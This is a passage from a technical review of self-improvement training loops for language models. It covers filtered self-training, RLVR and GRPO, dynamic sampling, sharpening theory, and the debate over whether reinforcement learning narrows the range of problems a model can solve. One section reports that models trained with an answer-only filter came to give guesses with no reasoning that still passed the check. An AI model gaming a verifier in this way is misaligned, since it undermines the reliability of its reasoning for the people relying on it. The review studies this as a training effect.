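The grouped method needs groups that reflect real differences, and Jiang and colleagues expect no benefit from random ones. Thangarasa and Taylor (2018) point out in *Self-Paced Learning with Adaptive Deep Visual Embeddings* that groups can also go out of date, because a deep network's representation of the data changes during training while the clusters in the 2014 method stay fixed. They relearn the clusters throughout training, and report faster convergence and higher final accuracy on image classification. They also note that plain self-paced selection can leave some classes with very few examples, which is a form of narrowing across problems even though every example has a label.

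### Self-improvement has no labels for its hard problems

Filtered self-training behaves like self-paced learning with a threshold that never rises. Besides the all-or-nothing rule, Meng and colleagues derive versions that reduce an example's weight gradually. In one of them, an example whose loss f is above the threshold λ gets a weight of e^(−α(f−λ)), where α sets how fast the weight falls. When α is 1 and λ is 0, the weight is e^(−f). If p(x) is the model's success rate on problem x and the loss is −log p(x), the usual loss for an event that should happen, then the weight is p(x), the same as in filtered self-training. The corresponding capped loss is the failure rate, 1 − p(x), which cannot exceed 1 however far the model is from solving the problem.

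A self-improving model cannot simply raise the threshold, because it lacks the labels. In the setting of Kumar and colleagues, the target outputs are "always observed", so when the threshold reaches a hard example, the model trains on the right answer even if it could not have produced that answer itself. The last rounds are ordinary training on the whole dataset. A self-improvement loop may have the final answer to a mathematics problem, but it trains the model on reasoning, and it has no reasoning to train on for a problem the model has never solved.

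With the schedule in the five-example case, self-paced learning would include a problem with a success rate of 0.001 (a loss of 6.9) by round 10. A loop that makes eight attempts per round would need about 125 rounds, on average, to produce one correct rollout, unless practice on other problems raised the success rate in the meantime. A problem with a success rate of exactly zero could enter the data only if practice on other problems raised that rate. The case for self-improvement as a curriculum therefore depends on transfer from easier problems.

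### Problems of intermediate difficulty

The modern version of the argument, used in RLVR, favours problems of intermediate difficulty over the easiest ones. A rollout on a problem with success rate p earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the reward has variance p(1 − p). GRPO needs rollouts on the same problem to earn different rewards, and any two do so with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance. The variance peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.09 at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and to about 0.01 at a success rate of 0.01.

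Some developers select problems by success rate before training starts. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical filter, which keeps problems that the model answers correctly in two to five of eight trials. A problem with a success rate of 0.5 passes 82% of the time, one with a rate of 0.1 passes 19% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01 passes about 0.3% of the time. The filter therefore removes most hard problems before training begins. If the developers never repeat it, those problems stay out even after the model has improved enough to learn from them.

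A high variance also does not guarantee that a problem is worth learning from. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, its success rate is 0.5 and the variance is at its maximum, but a lucky guess contains no reasoning worth reinforcing. In the two-task bandit of Schaul and colleagues, J(1 − J) determined which task suppressed the other. Choosing problems by p(1 − p) speeds up learning when skills support one another, but favours the tasks that were already ahead when they compete.

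### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system built on GRPO, tests problems for usefulness throughout training. In each round the model writes 16 rollouts per problem. The system drops every problem whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and samples other problems until the batch is full. The developers added this step, called dynamic sampling, because the model solved more and more problems on all 16 attempts as it improved. Those problems took up places in the batch without contributing to the update, so the updates became noisier.

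The developers trained a model with 32 billion parameters and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes, to the clipping rule, the loss and the treatment of overlong answers, brought the score to 42%. Dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. But the developers added the changes in only one order, so dynamic sampling might have helped less without the others. It also uses more rollouts per update, so part of the gain may come from the additional computation.

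The table shows how dynamic sampling would divide a batch among the four problems from the earlier example if the system drew each equally often.

| Success rate | Share of data in filtered self-training | Chance that 16 rollouts are mixed | Share of batch with dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 81% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 33% | nearly 100% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 81% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 15% | 5% |

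Dynamic sampling gives the two harder problems about a third of the batch, while filtered self-training gives them less than a twelfth of the data. The system also draws dropped problems again later, when the model may sometimes solve them.

Xiong and colleagues object that a model will never learn difficult problems if the system keeps discarding them for lack of a correct answer. This is true, but plain GRPO has the same defect, because it also learns nothing from a problem unless at least one rollout is correct. The filter replaces the discarded problems with others and doesn't change the balance between the easy and hard problems the model learns from.

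More attempts can often produce correct answers to hard problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model that Xiong and colleagues studied, solved 26.5% of a set of problems with one attempt and 81.3% with 256. So many groups of attempts that are all wrong come from problems the model can solve. Xiong and colleagues' method maximizes the average of log p(x) instead of p(x), where p(x) is the model's success rate on problem x. This multiplies each problem's gradient by 1/p(x), which cancels the factor that shrinks the signal from hard problems. It also removes the cap that self-paced learning puts on the loss from any one problem.

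Reweighting alone would not work, because a problem with no correct rollouts has no gradient to multiply. One version of the method therefore gives each problem a number of rollouts proportional to 1/√p, where p is its success rate estimated from earlier rounds, and applies the rest of the correction as a weight. Within preset limits, a problem with a success rate of 0.01 gets about seven times as many attempts as one with a rate of 0.5. Another version keeps sampling until it has collected enough correct answers. Xiong and colleagues report that training converged up to twice as fast as with GRPO on the same total sampling budget. The base model failed all 256 attempts on each of the remaining 18.7% of problems, so an adaptive budget of that size would still have found no correct answers to them at the start of training.

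*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a smaller change, adding fewer than 30 lines of code to *DAPO*. It increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems that have passed the dynamic-sampling filter, so it can strengthen a weak training signal but can't provide one for problems where every sampled answer is wrong.

### When easy problems lead to harder ones

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* sets out conditions under which a loop should keep improving. Its basic setting is filtered self-training with n questions per round and one attempt at each. Let V be its current average accuracy. Leaving out a small correction for chance, the theory guarantees with high probability that accuracy in the next round is at least

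1 − γ − C/√(nV)

The product nV is the expected number of correct answers, so a better model collects more training data and gets a better guarantee. The constant C depends on the model and the required confidence, and γ is the fraction of questions that the theory allows to lag far behind the rest.

With the illustrative values γ = 0 and C/√n = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% accuracy has a guaranteed accuracy of 63%, 75% and 77% after the first three rounds, and the guarantee then levels off just above 77%. If the model starts below about 4%, the guaranteed accuracy falls, because the model collects too few correct answers to learn from. If it starts at 90%, the guaranteed accuracy is only 79%, so the formula doesn't show that training will help. With four times as many questions, the guarantee rises for starting accuracies of roughly 1–89%, rather than 4–77%.

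These are lower bounds, so accuracy need not fall when the guarantee does. The assumptions are a more important limitation. Every question must have a success rate above zero, and on all but a fraction γ of the questions, the success rate must be at least a fixed fraction of the model's average. If the average doubles, so does this minimum. The theory shows how a curriculum can work when skills transfer, but it assumes that success rates on hard problems rise with those on easy ones, which is the point in dispute.

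The experiments support the prediction about moderate difficulty. The table shows six models' first-attempt accuracy before self-training and after three rounds of it. The DeepMind Mathematics figures are for easy problems from a collection of generated exercises.

| Model | GSM8K: start | Change | DeepMind Mathematics: start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.0% | −0.3 | 18.9% | +17.2 |
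| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.1% | −0.5 | 37.0% | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.4% | +3.2 | 55.9% | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1% | +2.1 | 74.0% | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.5% | +3.2 | 85.1% | +7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.6% | +5.2 | 97.9% | −1.2 |

The two Llama models got slightly worse on GSM8K and much better on the easier exercises, so a general inability to learn from their own answers doesn't explain their failure on GSM8K. The strongest model improved the most on GSM8K and got slightly worse on exercises it had almost mastered. But these results are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether the models improved on the hardest GSM8K problems as well as the rest, or whether they solved any problems they couldn't have solved before training if given more attempts.

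The number of questions also mattered. With 600 GSM8K questions per round, Qwen3-8B dropped from 27.5% to 21.6% after one round and recovered only to 23.5% after three. With 1,200 questions it gained 0.6 points over three rounds, and with 2,400 it gained 3.2. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question instead of one raised the gain to 5.3 points. This version keeps only the first correct answer to each question, so extra attempts add hard questions to the data without duplicating easy ones. Among the four example problems, the hardest would supply about 5% of the kept answers with 16 attempts, up from 0.7% with one.

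### Putting the problems in order

None of those runs sorted the problems by difficulty. The same theory compares a fixed mixture of difficulty levels with a staged curriculum that moves to a harder level each round. The curriculum has the better guarantee if the starting model is neither too weak nor too strong, there are enough questions, and the steps between levels are moderate. The order makes little difference if the levels are almost equally hard, and if they are far apart, a model that has finished one level solves too few problems at the next level to learn from.

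To test this, the researchers had a one-billion-parameter model find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network, a task whose difficulty they could control. When the model started at 35% to 55% accuracy, the curriculum in most cases began to beat the mixture at 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. That range is specific to this model and task. On GSM8K, self-training without a curriculum already roughly broke even at 1,200 questions.

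They then ran three rounds on DeepMind Mathematics with Qwen3-8B, using the dataset's own easy, medium and hard levels, and varied how strictly each round kept to its level. In nine of the ten problem types they report, the best schedule fell between a uniform mixture and a strict sequence. For long chains of addition and subtraction, the strict sequence beat the mixture by 10.6 points. A looser schedule beat the mixture by 17.1 points, with 87% of each round's problems coming from the current level and the rest from the other two. For finding the nearest integer root, the strict sequence did 6.6 points worse than the mixture.

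For several other types, the best schedule gained less than a point, which is often within the margin of error. The researchers also left out problem types where the schedule made less than a point of difference or the levels were too similar in difficulty, so the average benefit across all types is probably smaller than the average across these ten. The strict sequence did worse than the mixture on four of the ten, even though people had sorted the problems into levels in advance. A loop that relies only on success rates has to infer that order during training.

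## The case that the loop only concentrates what the model already knows

On the third view, training hardly changes the range of problems a model can solve, but makes it reliable at those it used to solve only occasionally. The first two accounts both expect the range to change, though in opposite directions. Graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must get different colours, is a clear example of the third view. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared a model with 1.5 billion parameters before and after a long run of RLVR. On hard puzzles, the original model was right on the first attempt 12% of the time, and the trained model 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved all of them.

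An improvement from 12% to 96% is valuable because a user can rarely make thousands of attempts or rely on a checker to pick out the right one. But if training does nothing else, each round starts with the same set of solvable problems as the last.

### Sharpening towards the model's own best guess

The most developed theory of this kind concerns loops without an answer key. A model that trains only on its own output gets no new information about the world, yet such training often improves it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains this by a gap between judging text and producing it. A model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a given text, but finding the text with the highest probability is much harder because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

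Suppose a model starts its answer with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A it has two equally likely endings, so each complete answer has a probability of 30%. After B it chooses one ending 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely word at each step leads to A and misses the most likely answer, which starts with B.

Huang and colleagues define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, a score that comes from the model alone. In their main analysis, the self-reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the starting model. Let y\*(x) be the most probable response to prompt x under that model. A new model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if it gives y\*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, it must give y\*(x)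 at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts.

One way to get there is to draw N responses to each prompt, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on it. The cost depends on

C = the average over prompts of 1/π(y\*(x) | x)

where π(y\*(x) | x) is the probability that the starting model gives its own best response. Huang and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient, so "coverage" here has a different meaning from the share of problems solved. Rare responses dominate the average. If the best response has a probability of 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is the average of 2 and 1,000, or 501.

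Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only draws responses and looks up their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples at least proportional to C, ignoring logarithmic factors. The fine-tuning method comes close to that minimum. An answer the model gives once in a million attempts is therefore out of reach in practice, because the loop would need about a million samples to see it once.

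This limit applies to blind sampling. Huang and colleagues also analyse a reinforcement learning version with a bonus for exploring unusual responses. The number of samples it needs depends on how much trying one response reveals about others, not on C. In one simple class of models, exploration reduces that number from exponential to polynomial. However, the target is still the response to which the starting model assigns the highest probability.

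If the model's most likely response is wrong, sharpening makes the model worse. For example, a model might give the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 90% of the time. One form of sharpening squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which cuts the right answer's probability to 1.2%.

In experiments, the self-reward often helped, but unevenly. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most probable of 50 responses to each prompt. Accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, which consists of competition problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K, compared with the original model choosing the most likely token at each step. When they selected responses by probability without training, drawing more responses sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was too weak to judge them or because the selection rule favoured short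 answers with little reasoning. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a loop for 15 rounds with majority votes as the answer key. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and later declined, and they liken the final phase to training the model on its own most confident outputs.

### The ideal update with an answer key

With an answer key, training can favour the right answer even when the model prefers a wrong one. Let w be the success rate on one problem before training and w′ the rate afterwards. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The ideal update maximizes the expected reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so a larger β puts more weight on reward and less on staying close. With only two outcomes, right and wrong, the quantity to maximize is

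w′ − (1/β)·[w′·log(w′/w) + (1 − w′)·log((1 − w′)/(1 − w))]

Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives

log(w′/(1 − w′)) = log(w/(1 − w)) + β

The update therefore multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^β, which is the same as

w′ = w·e^β / (w·e^β + 1 − w)

For w = 0.01 and β = 3, e^β is about 20.1, so w′ = 0.201/(0.201 + 0.99), or about 0.17. With β = 5, e^β is about 148 and w′ is about 0.60. If w is 0, the numerator is 0 and the success rate stays at 0 for any β. The table applies the formula to the four problems from the earlier example and to one the model can never solve.

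| Success rate before | After, β = 3 | After, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Average accuracy on the first four problems rises from 38% to 70% or 88%. Wu and colleagues prove that this update is the unique optimum and that it cannot lower pass@k for any k. It also preserves the proportions of different correct methods, as in Rad and colleagues' analysis.

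Because the softmax gives every possible text some probability, a language model's success rate is never exactly zero, but it can be too low to matter. With β = 5, a success rate of one in a million rises almost 150-fold, but 256 attempts would still solve the problem less than 4% of the time.

GRPO has a similar guarantee in its idealized form. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, solved for the exact optimum in each round, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model and without the clipping rule. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so β in effect becomes β/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate in the previous round. The boost to the log-odds is therefore about five times as large at a success rate of 0.01 as at 0.5. The success rate can rise or fall between rounds, but it always stays above the original model's rate, provided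 that rate was not zero.

### Where a loss of coverage could come from

The ideal update raises every success rate between 0 and 1, so any loss of coverage in practice must come from the ways actual training differs from it. Actual training uses a finite number of samples, updates the same parameters for every problem, and relies on a verifier that may be wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) states explicitly that the guarantee for GRPO assumes rewards without errors.

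Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, uses the same formula to argue that the exact optimum cannot explain lost coverage, and proposes finite sampling combined with shared parameters as the cause. On a problem with a success rate of 0.002, 98.4% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, and those groups have no direct effect under GRPO. But training on other problems changes parameters that the rare solution also depends on, so the solution may become even rarer before a correct rollout is sampled.

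Shared parameters can do harm even without bad luck in sampling, as the two-task bandit of Schaul and colleagues showed.

### The finding that made this view prominent

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RLVR, allowing both the same number of attempts per problem, up to 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others. They tested mathematics on six benchmarks, from grade-school problems to competitions, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all trained with GRPO. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics with images.

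With one attempt, the trained models did better, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points. With more attempts, the starting models overtook them, typically between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the starting 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The base and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as the probability of the base model's own more likely solutions. Two problems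 are a very small sample, but the result fits the idea that training selects from solutions the model already writes.

Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition-level problems and held back 821 for testing. The table shows the results with GRPO.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
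|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At step 150, first-attempt accuracy had more than doubled while coverage had barely changed, as expected if training only concentrates what the model already knows. Five other algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 on the test problems ranging from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. By step 450, coverage was down by about 5 points, or about 43 test problems. Critics attribute this to overtraining rather than a limit of reinforcement learning.

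These runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, adding a small one barely changed first-attempt accuracy but greatly lowered pass@128, so a KL penalty does not by itself reproduce the ideal update. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved coverage slightly, which is consistent with the finite-sampling explanation, but the base model still had higher coverage at large k.

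### A crossing is more than concentration predicts

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds no new reasoning ability and that it reduces the range of problems a model can solve. The concentration view explains only the first conclusion. If training raises the success rate on every problem, the trained model's pass@k curve lies above the original model's at every k, and the two curves meet only as both approach their maximum. So if the curves cross, and measurement error isn't the cause, the success rate must have fallen on at least one problem.

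Suppose training changes the success rates on the four example problems from 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 to 0.99, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.001. Average first-attempt accuracy rises from 38% to 60%. The trained model solves more problems on average when given up to 18 attempts at each, and fewer when given 19 or more. With 100 attempts, it solves 77% on average, while the original solves 91%. This gap comes entirely from the fourth problem, whose success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

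Averages can also hide problems that a model newly solves. Wu and colleagues therefore compared models question by question, mostly with 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question. One comparison covered 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, logic, programming and general knowledge. A later version of the model from the graph-colouring example failed 175 questions that its starting model had solved, and solved 48 that its starting model had not. Both models solved 2,388. Luck in sampling alone would produce about as many gains as losses. Most of the result is therefore concentration, with a smaller net loss that concentration can't explain.

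The 48 gains do not refute the view either. A model that fails all of 8,192 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate as high as 0.037%, at the 95% confidence level. With a success rate of 0.03%, it would usually fail to solve the problem in 1,024 attempts. The ideal update with β = 5 would raise that rate to about 4%, and the trained model would almost always solve the problem within 1,024 attempts. This would look like a new ability, although training had only made an existing solution more likely. To tell the two apart, researchers would need enough samples from the starting model to rule out a success rate that training could plausibly have amplified.

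### What pass@k measures at large k

Much of the disagreement is about whether solving a problem once in hundreds of attempts counts as being able to solve it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on both sides and warns that the choice of metric and sampling budget can reverse the conclusion. Yue and colleagues treat pass@k as a measure of a model's potential. They concede that random typing would eventually produce any solution, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are a realistic budget.

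The main objection is that a model can reach a short answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would hit the right one about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k on such tasks increasingly reflects chance as k grows, and proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. This excludes most lucky guesses but also makes the measure depend on reliability. With τ = 0.2, the starting model in the four-problem example covers two problems and covers all four after the ideal update with β = 5, so Cover@τ would show a gain in ability even though the update only increased reliability.

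Another remedy is to check the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that RLVR favours sound reasoning even when the verifier checks only the answer, because sound reasoning more often leads to a right one. Suppose 20% of rollouts use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%. With large groups, the average GRPO advantage is then about +1.46 for sound rollouts and −0.36 for flawed ones. A flawed rollout with the right answer gets the same advantage as a sound one with the right answer, so RLVR favours sound reasoning only on average.

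To test this, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and another language model classifies the reasoning as correct. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO* with its base model. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. This would mean that many of the base model's correct answers at high K came from unsound reasoning.

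That conclusion depends on how well the judge detects bad reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each without changing the final answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones, and two larger judges did no better. The judge may still catch cruder errors than a single wrong number. Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k differed by an average of 19.7 points on models from the Qwen2.5 family, which includes the base model that Wen and colleagues tested, but by 4.1 points on newer models.

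Taşaltı and colleagues also found that letting models write longer solutions could raise pass@64 by more than fifty points. A low score at large k can therefore mean that a model reached its length limit, so comparisons need to hold both length limits and the number of attempts equal. Yue and colleagues gave both models the same 16,384-token limit in their mathematics tests.

People who read the solutions found less guessing than the critics suspected. Yue and colleagues inspected the correct answers to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, with one ambiguous problem left out for the base model. After a manual check of a random sample, *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning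 supported most correct answers, including at larger k. These samples are small, and one sound solution per problem doesn't show how many of the other correct answers were lucky guesses.

Yue and colleagues also removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without writing out any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 showed a similar pattern. Programming is a stronger test, because a guessed program almost never passes a full set of unit tests. The starting models overtook the trained ones at large k on programming problems too, so lucky guesses cannot fully explain the crossing.

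## Do hard problems disappear from filtered self-training data?

When researchers count the solutions kept for filtered self-training, they find that only a very small share come from hard problems. There is much less evidence that models lose the ability to solve these problems, at least when the filter checks solutions against an answer key.

### Counting the kept solutions

Ding and colleagues made early measurements in 2024 on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. In the first round, each model trained on human-written solutions. Later rounds used the usual loop of sampling k attempts per problem and checking them against an answer key, but each round started again from the original pretrained model, as in STaR.

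The self-generated solutions differed from the human-written ones in three ways. On MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, the self-generated data contained a smaller share of hard problems. The self-generated solutions were also generally shorter, most often around 200 tokens, and had lower perplexity under Llama3-8B. Of the three differences, the one in difficulty is the strongest evidence that hard problems go missing. Lower perplexity doesn't show this, because language models usually assign higher probability to text by similar models than to human text.

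In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) tracked the training data from round to round. They trained vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 7,183 mathematics problems with diagrams. They ran five rounds and, like Ding and colleagues, restarted from the same base model each time.

The five difficulty levels contained roughly equal numbers of problems, but the easiest supplied 51.1% of Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct's correct solutions and the hardest about 1.5%. In a run with four attempts per problem, problems the model solved every time made up a growing share of the data over the rounds, while those it solved only once made up a shrinking share. Guo and colleagues call this a Matthew effect, the sociologists' term for the rich getting richer.

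### What a shrinking share can mean

Part of the imbalance follows from how Guo and colleagues defined difficulty. They had Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct attempt every problem 64 times and sorted the problems by how often it solved them. Level 1 therefore contains the problems this model solves most often, which supply the most correct solutions in any filtered dataset.

Suppose the model's success rates on the five levels were 61%, 33%, 17%, 7% and 2%. The average would be 24%, about the same as the model's accuracy before any self-training. Level 1 would then supply 51% of the correct solutions and level 5 only 1.7%. A single round of sampling from the base model could therefore produce almost exactly the reported imbalance. The comparison by Ding and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because the levels in MATH come with the dataset.

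It is also unclear how the kept data changes over rounds. A problem's share of that data depends on its success rate relative to the average. If the average is 24%, a problem the model always solves gets about 4.2 times its original share (1/0.24). Self-training raised the model's test accuracy to about 43%, and at that average the same problem would get only 2.3 times its original share.

Each mastered problem therefore loses weight as the model improves, but the mastered group can still grow because more problems join it. A problem can leave the one-in-four group because the model now solves it three times in four or because the model no longer solves it at all, and the group's size doesn't show which happened.

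Another test by Guo and colleagues suggests that the model became better at using the diagrams in hard problems, even though those problems made up very little of its training data. The base model did about equally well on them with and without the image, so many of its correct answers were probably guesses. After ordinary self-training, seeing the image helped substantially.

### Shorter answers to the hardest problems

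The change in the length of the kept answers is more worrying. Guo and colleagues found that harder problems got longer answers than easier ones in the first round, but shorter answers by the fifth. Answers to the easiest problems barely changed in length, while answers to the hardest shrank by 56.5%, to an average of 136 tokens. Some kept answers had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning.

A filter that checks only the final answer could cause this. Some of the problems are multiple-choice, and a guess on a question with four options is right 25% of the time. If the model reaches the right option only 15% of the time when it works through a hard question, a guess is more likely to pass the filter than a worked attempt. Training on the answers that pass then teaches the model to skip the reasoning, which narrows how it approaches a given problem.

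The effect varied between models. On a test set of 797 problems, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct gave 4 wrong answers without any reasoning before self-training and 36 afterwards. For InternVL2.5-4B, the number rose only from 0 to 1.

### Does the imbalance cause the plateau?

In both studies the improvement soon stopped. Ding and colleagues saw the largest gains in the first round and no further progress after the third. With only one or two attempts per problem, three of their four models ended up worse than after training on the human-written solutions. Guo and colleagues saw early gains followed by a plateau, and sometimes a decline. Both groups attribute this to the imbalance between easy and hard problems, but self-training on a fixed set of problems would eventually level off anyway, once the model stopped solving new ones.

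To test their explanation, Ding and colleagues took every problem that the model had failed on all k attempts and added a human-written reference solution. Accuracy on GSM8K was then higher than with the plain loop, for every model and number of attempts they tried. However, the added solutions change three things at once:

- Hard problems get more weight.
- The model sees reasoning that it might never have produced itself.
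- The loop regains human-written data that it had used in the first round and then dropped.

The third change matters most when k, the number of attempts per problem, is small. With one attempt, a weak model leaves many problems unsolved, so the reference solutions restore much of the original human dataset. The test shows that the missing solutions are useful, but it can't show that the mix of easy and hard problems was holding the model back.

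In another experiment, Ding and colleagues used no outside solutions. Instead, they gave the model up to 64 or 128 extra attempts at each problem it had solved in fewer than half of its first eight tries. The table shows the share of training problems the model solved at least once and its average test accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Solved, 8 attempts | Solved, up to 64 extra | Solved, up to 128 extra | Accuracy, 8 attempts | Accuracy, up to 64 extra | Accuracy, up to 128 extra |
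|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 77.1% | 80.7% | 21.5% | 23.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.6% | 86.4% | 88.7% | 36.9% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9% | 82.5% | 85.1% | 25.2% | 28.2% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 79.8% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 52.4% |

The first increase raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3 points and required about three to five times as many samples in total. The second helped the models solve slightly more training problems, but accuracy barely changed for two models and fell for the other two. DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on MATH dropped from 33.1% to 25.8%. Solving more training problems doesn't guarantee a better model. Correct answers to very hard problems may come with poor reasoning, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge their filter can't detect.

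Guo and colleagues gave every problem the same number of attempts and varied that number between models. The model with 16 attempts per problem was 3.9 points ahead of the one with four after one round, but 0.4 points behind after five. Giving every problem more attempts brings more hard problems into the data but doesn't change each problem's expected share of it, so the result doesn't show whether those shares limit the model.

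Changing only each problem's share of the training data had mixed effects. When Guo and colleagues repeated the kept solutions until every solved problem had equal weight, accuracy on their main test set rose by 2.5 to 4.9 points, but the repetition also lengthened training. Limiting the number of solutions per problem, which evens out the data while shortening training, helped one model and hurt the other. The imbalance probably lowers accuracy somewhat, but neither study shows that it causes the plateau. A better test would keep the number of training examples fixed and vary only the mix of difficulties.

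Guo and colleagues found that the improved models wrote better training data than the base model did with the same number of attempts, which supports the view of the loop as a curriculum. They pooled eight samples per problem from each of five rounds and compared them with 40 samples per problem drawn from the base model all at once. InternVL2.5-4B scored 65.0% on the main test set after training on the pooled samples and 59.1% after training on the base model's samples. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct showed a similar difference with 80 samples per problem.

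### When the verifier makes mistakes

The studies discussed so far used an answer key. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead tested loops in which the model checks its own work, using GSM8K and four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote solutions, judged each one correct or incorrect with a brief justification, and trained on those it accepted.

This filter was weak and let many wrong solutions into the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.2% of problems per attempt at the start, and accepted solutions were right only 57.2% of the time on average. For all four models, the advantage of accepted solutions over unfiltered ones nearly vanished within two or three rounds. For the smallest model, pass@k rose over the rounds at small k but fell at large k. The same happened on MATH.

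Song and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K experiment on the smallest model with other verifiers. Pass@k at large k fell when the 72-billion-parameter model was the judge, but not when they used an answer key. They attribute this to the smaller model settling on wrong answers that the judge accepts.

A verifier that is right most of the time can still cause this loss if it accepts wrong answers to a particular problem more often than right ones. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 95%. If the verifier accepts 50% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. After five rounds the success rate is 0.5%, and the chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts has dropped from 99% to 39%. Average accuracy can rise throughout if the verifier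 does better on other problems. An answer key accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so it can't lower the success rate in this way.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

In studies that filtered solutions with an answer key, Ding and colleagues and Guo and colleagues found that hard problems make up very little of the training data, while Song and colleagues found no loss of coverage. These findings are compatible because a problem can supply a tiny share of the data while the model's success rate on it stays the same or rises. The first two studies didn't track pass@k at large k over the training rounds, so their counts can't show that the model lost ability.

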